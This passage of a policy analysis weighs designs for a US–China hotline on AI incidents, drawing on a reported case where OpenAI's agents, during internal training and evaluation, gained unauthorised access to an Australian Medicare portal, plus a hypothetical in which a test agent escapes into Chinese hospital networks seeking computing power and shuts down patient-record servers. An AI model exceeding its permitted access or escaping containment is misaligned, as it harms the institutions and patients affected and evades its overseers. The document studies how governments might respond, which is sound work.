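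A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee speed. Services Australia has had to report breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator, and auditors found that 117 of its 165 reports between 2018–19 and 2024–25 came 50 or more days after it learned of the breach. An earlier internal audit found that it was also missing the 30-day legal deadline for assessing such breaches. By that standard, OpenAI's 29 days were not unusual. Large organisations seem to spend the time in similar ways, checking facts and deciding whom to tell, and a deadline has little effect unless somebody enforces it.

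Australia could also bypass Washington by requiring companies that do business there to report directly to Canberra. This would be quicker than a message between governments and would probably have worked in June, since OpenAI wants to be on good terms with Australia. China has less leverage over an American laboratory with no Chinese customers. The laboratory might also hesitate to tell the Chinese government about a weakness in a Chinese ministry without asking its own government first. So between the United States and China, the report would probably have to go through a government office, with staff who can judge within hours whether Beijing should be told.

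### What should trigger a notice

Three specialists told VOA what they expect the US–China channel to cover, and the Medicare breach is a convenient test of each suggestion.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Medicare breach clearly fits this description, so OpenAI could have sent a notification on 12 August without waiting for anyone to assess the damage.

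The cases at the other Australian sites are less clear. OpenAI said its agents tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, so they gained no unauthorised access there. They retrieved survey statistics and settings from Victoria's health department, and OpenAI said it was unclear whether these should have been accessible, because that depended on the department's policies. Marles had earlier described what the agents did on the other sites as "entirely normal". In a case like Victoria's, only the victim can say whether the access was unauthorised, so a sender who wanted to be sure would have to ask the receiver, and that would already notify it. A rule that also covered suspected access would be simpler. It would produce more notices, possibly dozens from a single review, but most of them could wait for a weekly list.

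Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Australia would not have been notified under that test, because the portal held no personal records and Marles said the files were not particularly sensitive. Governments would find Chan's threshold easier to accept, and a duty officer who receives only a couple of notices a year will read them all. But a hospital knows immediately when it loses its computers. Its government would learn the cause from a notice, which could prevent a dangerous mistake about who was responsible, but the incident itself would already be known. Chan's test therefore leaves out the incidents that the other side is least likely to discover on its own.

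It also requires someone to measure the harm before sending the notice. OpenAI spent four weeks checking, and its first email was still wrong about the credentials. The Australian government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September. A sender applying a harm test in August could easily have reached the wrong answer, and would have had a strong incentive to decide that no notice was needed.

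Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divided incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The Medicare breach belongs with the accidents, since it happened during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. The distinction is useful in a notice because the receiver most wants to know whether the intrusion was deliberate, and that is the hardest thing to work out from its own records. As a trigger for sending a notice, the distinction would need a further condition, because models behave unexpectedly in laboratories all the time and neither government will want to report every case that was contained there.

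Sisson also said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A statistics portal is far less critical, so by her test the incident was a matter for officials. Albanese could have waited nine days to hear about it without much harm. But the National Cyber Security Coordinator had other government systems to check and learned of it just as late.

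## Proposals for an AI incident channel, tested against the record

A clear trigger is of little use if nobody takes the message, and China has often declined American calls in a crisis. Neither government has published a design for the AI channel that would avoid this problem. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. Several researchers outside government have published designs, which can reasonably be tested against the Indian, Pakistani and Korean record.

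### The lines an AI channel would join

The fullest account of what happens when Americans call Beijing is Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), an article by two American specialists on Chinese foreign policy. It describes these cases:

- In 1999, after NATO accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days.
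- In 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in mid-air. The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador in Beijing.
- In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. Its crew acknowledged US radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them.
- In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Neither the US defense secretary nor the country's top general could reach his Chinese counterpart.
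- In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its airspace. China's defence minister refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin over the Defense Telephone Link, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

Some calls went better. In the autumn of 2020 the Chinese military feared that Trump might attack before the US election, and General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, used the defence link to reassure his counterpart. *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen 2023), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the two generals talked again for over an hour after a mob attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. Chen also reports that Clinton used the leaders' line in 1998 to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, though Pakistan went on to test them.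 If Chen is right, the line has had at least one serious use, although Walker and Facini found no sign of any.

China seems to answer hotline calls when it fears an American attack and to refuse them when it has a grievance. An American AI agent loose in a Chinese network could easily cause both fear and a grievance, so neither pattern is a safe guide to whether China would answer.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders think hotlines encourage American forces to take risks near China, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to gain leverage. Junior officials have little authority to talk to foreigners and could face accusations of foreign influence if they did. They therefore wait for the top leadership to settle on a response, which can take days.

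The worry that a hotline would encourage risky operations applies less to laboratory accidents, since a hotline would not lead anyone to cause one on purpose. The lack of authority is just as much a problem for an AI channel, and the channel's design has to address it.

Even a willing counterpart may be slow to reach. The Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The figure comes from them alone, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the link is better suited to scheduled talks than to emergencies.

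### Did China suspend the defence link in 2022?

Accounts differ on whether China suspended the link. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended "the hotline" after Pelosi's visit and agreed in November 2023 to restore it. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* describes a suspension of military communication channels in general. Elmgren and Koh write that China never formally suspended the link but cancelled so many related military talks that the link became unusable in practice.

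Elmgren and Koh are probably right that China did not suspend the telephone link. Austin tried it in February 2023, during the supposed suspension, and the Chinese ministry attributed the failed call to the political atmosphere, not to a closed line. The more specific accounts of what China called off also list meetings. Chen mentions the annual maritime safety talks, and Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, adds dialogues on law enforcement and climate change. News reports may have wrongly taken "military channels" to include the telephone. An official Chinese notice that listed the link as suspended would disprove this reading.

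The answer made no difference to Austin, but it matters for drafting an agreement. If Elmgren and Koh are right, China could have promised never to suspend the link, kept that promise, and still refused his call.

### Military talks in 2026

Military contacts had recovered by November 2026. The working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). Some reports called this the group's first meeting, probably because it was the first since the September summit, but the Chinese defence ministry counted it as the fourth (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S*, 2026).

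Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese militaries had agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. China had proposed the memorandum and wanted it, but by mid-November it was delayed because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover, according to South China Morning Post sources cited in Kommersant's *США и Китай пытаются согласовать военный меморандум*.

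This fits a pattern that Freeman and McFarland describe. China is often glad to negotiate crisis lines after a quarrel, because negotiating helps repair relations, but then doesn't use the lines in the next quarrel. Its agreement to an AI channel is therefore weak evidence that it will answer calls on that channel.

### The proposals

Elmgren and Koh want a new channel that is civilian, voluntary and confined to technical facts. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, stolen models and misuse by criminals or other non-state actors. It would exclude attacks clearly made by a government, and officials would not use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. Three tiers would determine when and how the two sides use the channel. Elmgren and Koh draw on a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident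 and responding to one, so the tiers presumably run from routine exchanges to contact during an emergency.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a separate IAPS plan by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. It would have a coordinating group and several subgroups, and would include people from industry. Participants would agree on definitions, share information, write the procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

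Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, made an earlier case for either a dedicated AI hotline or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024). He starts from two American–Soviet agreements, the 1963 hotline agreement and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, under which the two countries committed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. In one of his two scenarios, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. In the other, a civilian model in a third country starts accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and China wants to call Washington about it.

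Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, put less weight on the line itself and argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Brookings has a similar but more specific proposal, in which technical experts from government agencies meet frequently to share research and plans without bargaining over them.

The one-page brief *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* has much less authority, but it is useful because it gives specific numbers.

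| Proposal | Who answers | Routine exchange | What triggers a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Foreign ministries, with AI agencies behind them | Regular non-emergency contact | An AI event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Godek and Elmgren | Appointed representatives and expert subgroups | Information on risks, incidents and domestic rules | Procedures that the dialogue would write |
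| Ruhl | A new AI line, or the leaders' and defence lines | More regular use of hotlines in general | AI accidents, and possibly planned training runs |
| The one-page brief | National AI safety institutes | Joint review of reports | More than one person dead or seriously harmed, losses above $200,000, or infrastructure down for over an hour |

The plans are partly compatible. Governments could use a dialogue to write the rules for a hotline, and Elmgren and Koh say their channel could be part of one. But a government short of time and goodwill has to choose which to set up first.

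### Civilians or soldiers

Elmgren and Koh propose that the State Department lead for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with the big AI laboratories. In Beijing, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh choose civilian agencies because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military contacts, as they did in 2022.

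In South Asia, the military hotline has been more durable than the diplomatic one. Officers kept the DGMO line going through the Kargil war, while specialists disagree about whether the foreign secretaries' line still works. The India–Pakistan record alone would favor giving the AI channel to the armed forces.

The difference probably comes from what the officers have to discuss. Indian and Pakistani troops face each other every day, and each army needs to know what last night's firing meant. American and Chinese forces also meet at sea and in the air, but China objects to the Americans being there. Discussing how to operate safely would partly accept their presence, so Beijing can express its objection by refusing to talk, while giving up little. Using a hotline for runaway AI agents would not imply that acceptance, no matter who staffed it.

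Civilian status doesn't protect a line either. Civilian officials staff the Korean liaison line, which North Korea has cut ten times. In 2022 China suspended climate talks along with military talks. The Korean air traffic lines have a better record than most because they are technical and both sides need them.

The United States and China have a similar arrangement in their space line. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese security policy, told Mishra (2024) in *China: Nuclear Crisis Communications and Risk Reduction* that an American military space centre can use it to send collision warnings directly to its Chinese counterpart, without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. Messages on the defence hotline reportedly go first to a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, and that office decides where to forward them. The space line's direct route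 is the better model for an AI incident channel.

So the case for civilian hosts is good, but it rests more on expertise than on political safety. CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration could understand a technical notice and know which laboratory to ring, which a foreign ministry could not do alone. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes the related argument that, without agencies that can evaluate models and authorise action, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

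The armed forces still need to see the notices. If an American agent got into a Chinese power company, Chinese officers might start preparing a response before the Cyberspace Administration had told them it was an accident. The US centre that exchanges nuclear notices with Moscow has a State Department director and a senior military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh mention this arrangement but suggest that the deputy in an AI version come from CAISI. A military liaison officer on each side would be a worthwhile addition and would give every message a second reader. In July 2004, South Korean naval officers kept a North Korean radio reply from their superiors, and withholding a message is harder when another office has the same text.

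### What to exchange when nothing is wrong

Nearly all proposals for an AI channel include regular contact, and the Tuesday call between the Indian and Pakistani armies is the best evidence for this practice. Chen disagrees in part because he thinks Washington should save its hotlines for emergencies, so that Beijing comes to see a call as a serious last resort. Milley's calls support his view, since China took them when it was truly worried.

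The two views conflict less than they seem to. Chen is writing about calls between ministers and generals, who would lose interest in weekly calls. Duty officers can test a line every day without involving them. Beijing has reportedly received holiday greetings on its hotlines, which at least shows that the equipment works, but greetings give no practice in reading technical notices.

The harder problem is finding something to say every week. Each side could send the other a list of minor incidents at the same hour on a fixed day, as India and Pakistan do with lists of their nuclear sites each January. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations in 2026 after searching its old records, so there may be plenty of material. The lists could be short and leave out anything that would help an intruder.

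Another candidate is reports of flaws in open-source software, which hospitals and companies in both countries use. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix open-source flaws. Six people involved in unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost every topic. The samples are tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials' greater pessimism is notable because they had negotiated with Beijing.

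Meetings alone are a weak form of routine. The maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren take as their model have survived since 1998, but China did not attend in 2020 after a dispute about the agenda, and it cancelled the 2022 round. Global Times reported that the two sides met in May and November 2026. At that pace, one cancellation leaves about a year without contact. More frequent contact would make a gap less damaging, though it would also give an angry government more calls to refuse, as in Korea.

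### What should trigger a notice

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would keep minor events out of the channel, but it would also have excluded the Australian Medicare breach and most other intrusions that a victim is unlikely to find without help. Their information-sharing tier might catch some of these, but probably not quickly.

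The numbers in the one-page brief are easier to apply, and $200,000 is a low threshold. However, the brief gives governments 48 hours to report, counted from the incident rather than its discovery. OpenAI may have taken as long as 55 days to learn of the Medicare breach, in which case its government would have missed the deadline before anyone knew there was something to report.

Ruhl would add advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. India and Pakistan have given each other notice of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement, so even bitter rivals can do this for planned events. But training runs are commercial secrets, whereas missile tests are hard to hide, so asking for notice of training runs at the start could make the whole agreement fail. Advance notice also wouldn't help with accidents, as the BrahMos launch in 2022 showed.

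Excluding hostile acts by governments is sensible in an agreement but hard to apply during an incident. In the first hour, the injured side most wants to know whether the event was an accident or an attack, and it can't yet tell. If "no attribution" means that a Chinese duty officer may not ask "Is this yours?", the channel would fail in its main purpose. The rule should stop officials from using the line to accuse each other while still letting a government ask about an event and admit to one of its own.

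Elmgren and Koh think notices must be voluntary, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to sign anything stricter. Yet the DGMOs made a general promise in 2021 to use their hotline, and neither is known to have called the other about the missile a year later. Washington could address this without a treaty by ordering its own duty officers to send a first notice within an hour of learning about an intrusion, and Beijing could do the same. The agreement between them would stay voluntary, but duty officers would be required to send the notice.

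Elmgren and Koh also want to start before either country has good rules for laboratories to report to their own government. Paul Triolo, the consultant who spoke to VOA, would put domestic rules first. The Australian case supports Triolo's view of what makes a channel work, since the government had nothing to act on until OpenAI wrote. But the channel and the domestic rules can be developed at the same time. The terrorism hotline that India and Pakistan announced in 2011 stalled over technical specifications, which is a reason to get the equipment and desks ready while legislators debate the rules.

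### How to know that a message is real

The proposals give little space to verifying who is calling. The one-page brief relies on "existing secure national points of contact", which is a start. In 2008, a hoax call put Pakistan's air force on alert because staff put through a caller who sounded plausible, and voices are now easier to fake.

Text is easier to check than speech. The two offices could exchange digital keys in person and use them to sign each message. A signature that matches the key shows the message came from the other office and that nobody has altered it. If the signature doesn't match, the receiver would call a number it already has. Text also gives translators time, which is useful between two countries whose officers rarely share a language.

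Even if the message did come from CAISI, it could still be false. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, told Channel 4 News in *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* that each side must be able to convince the other that an agent acted on its own. In the same report, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing worried that low trust makes an accident look deliberate.

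A sender cannot prove that it meant no harm, but it could make its message more believable by listing the addresses the agent used, the times it connected and the files it changed, which the victim could compare with its own records. The list is most convincing if it includes things the victim had not noticed, because a spy would have no reason to reveal them. It is much less convincing after the victim has complained, because a spy would then also claim it was an accident. This is a strong practical reason to report quickly. India missed that advantage in 2022, when it confirmed the missile launch a day after Pakistan had shown the radar track on television.

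### When nobody replies

Some Americans worry that China will demand concessions in return for joining the channel. Elmgren and Koh think the best safeguard is for both governments to see similar risks, since neither would then want to hold up a channel it expects to benefit from. They see signs of this shared view in both countries' alarm over Mythos and in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Shared need might also help to keep a channel open, as it probably has with the Korean air traffic lines. But it did not keep the Korean navies' exchange about illegal fishing going, so a design still has to allow for one side to stop answering.

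Freeman and McFarland largely assume silence and look for ways to manage it. They like Ruhl's idea of a text line on which the receiver can acknowledge a message without replying to it. A junior Chinese official could then confirm that the text had arrived without needing the leadership's permission to reply. Vincent Brooks, the former US commander in Korea, also valued acknowledgement. The system should probably also record automatically when a message reaches the other office's computer, so that the sender can tell a technical fault from a decision not to acknowledge the message.

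Freeman and McFarland also recommend attaching a non-partisan coordinator to the US National Security Council, who would stay in post when administrations change. They recommend more unofficial contacts too, which helped in 2020 when retired officers and scholars told the Pentagon how worried the Chinese military was. Such contacts are good for explaining moods but poor for delivering technical details, such as a list of network addresses, at short notice.

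Judging by the Korean record, a second route should be one that the receiving side already uses, as North Korea's army uses the UN Command telephone. China has used intermediaries before. Zhao told Mishra that it passed messages to Washington through Pakistan and Romania in the early 1970s. Today the obvious second routes are the two embassies and the cyber hotline set up in 2016. Which route the two sides chose would matter less than choosing it in advance and testing it occasionally.

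### A hypothetical: the hospital network

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that an American laboratory is testing escapes its test environment and enters the network of a group of Chinese hospitals. While looking for spare computing power, it shuts down the servers that hold patient records. Doctors switch to paper, and ambulances go to other hospitals. After 15 minutes, an alarm goes off at the laboratory, which stops the agent and calls CAISI. The laboratory has to call immediately under a domestic rule that the United States would first have to write. The shortest deadline in California's law is 24 hours, and this example ends at the 24-hour mark.

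**With a responsive counterpart**

One hour in, CAISI's duty officer has sent a short signed text in both languages to the Cyberspace Administration, with a copy to the foreign ministry. It says that an American company's AI agent has entered the hospitals' network, that nobody intended this, that the company has stopped the agent, and that the hospitals should block the listed addresses. It gives no cause but states when the next message will come. A Chinese officer acknowledges the text within minutes and forwards the addresses to the hospitals. He asks only whether the agent changed any patient's records.

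The officer in Washington could send this under a rule about unauthorised access. Under the one-page brief's rule, the disruption would only just have lasted the hour needed to count as an incident. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, he would have to know that the agent had endangered life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response, when he may know only that it got into a server.

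Six hours in, the laboratory has read the agent's logs. A second message answers the question about records, identifies which backup is safe to restore, and corrects the first message by adding that the agent also used a stolen password. The Chinese side reports that a clinic in another city has the same problem, which the laboratory had missed. Both governments have told their leaders, who don't need to talk yet.

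After one day, most of the servers are running. The two offices agree on a few sentences for the press, so that both publics hear the same story. They have not settled who should pay. Some Chinese officials still suspect espionage, but they have had a day to compare the American account with their own records.

**With a silent counterpart**

*One hour.* The same text goes out. The system shows that it reached the Chinese office, but nobody acknowledges it. Because the text is complete, anyone who reads it can still block the addresses. After 15 minutes without an acknowledgement, the duty officer follows his written instructions and sends the text through the US embassy in Beijing. He could also ask for a call on the Defense Telephone Link, but that requires 48 hours' notice, so the call would take place about a day after this example ends.

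*After six hours*, there is still no reply. The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer in 2001, so officials may only be waiting for instructions, and Washington should not treat the silence as hostile. It sends the second message on schedule, with the safe backup and the correction about the password. It may also publish the addresses to block, so that engineers at the hospitals can find them without their government's help. This resembles using a loudspeaker at Panmunjom, and the drawback is that journalists will ask what happened. The public version should leave out the stolen password and the weakness that let the agent in.

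After one day, Chinese state media have blamed an American cyberattack. Washington can publish the times of its messages, which show that it admitted the accident before anyone accused it. The times may not persuade Beijing, but Chinese officials who doubt the attack theory can cite them. Nobody has told the laboratory about the clinic in the other city, where the servers are still down.

When the Chinese side doesn't reply, the main loss is the information only it has. One-way messages can still deliver the warning and the technical facts, but the sender won't receive questions or reports of further victims.

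The case is worse if the Americans are the silent ones, for instance because the laboratory delays telling CAISI while its lawyers check the facts. The Cyberspace Administration may then ask about the intrusion before the duty officer in Washington has heard of it. He should acknowledge the question at once, say he is checking rather than deny the intrusion, and call every large laboratory that night.
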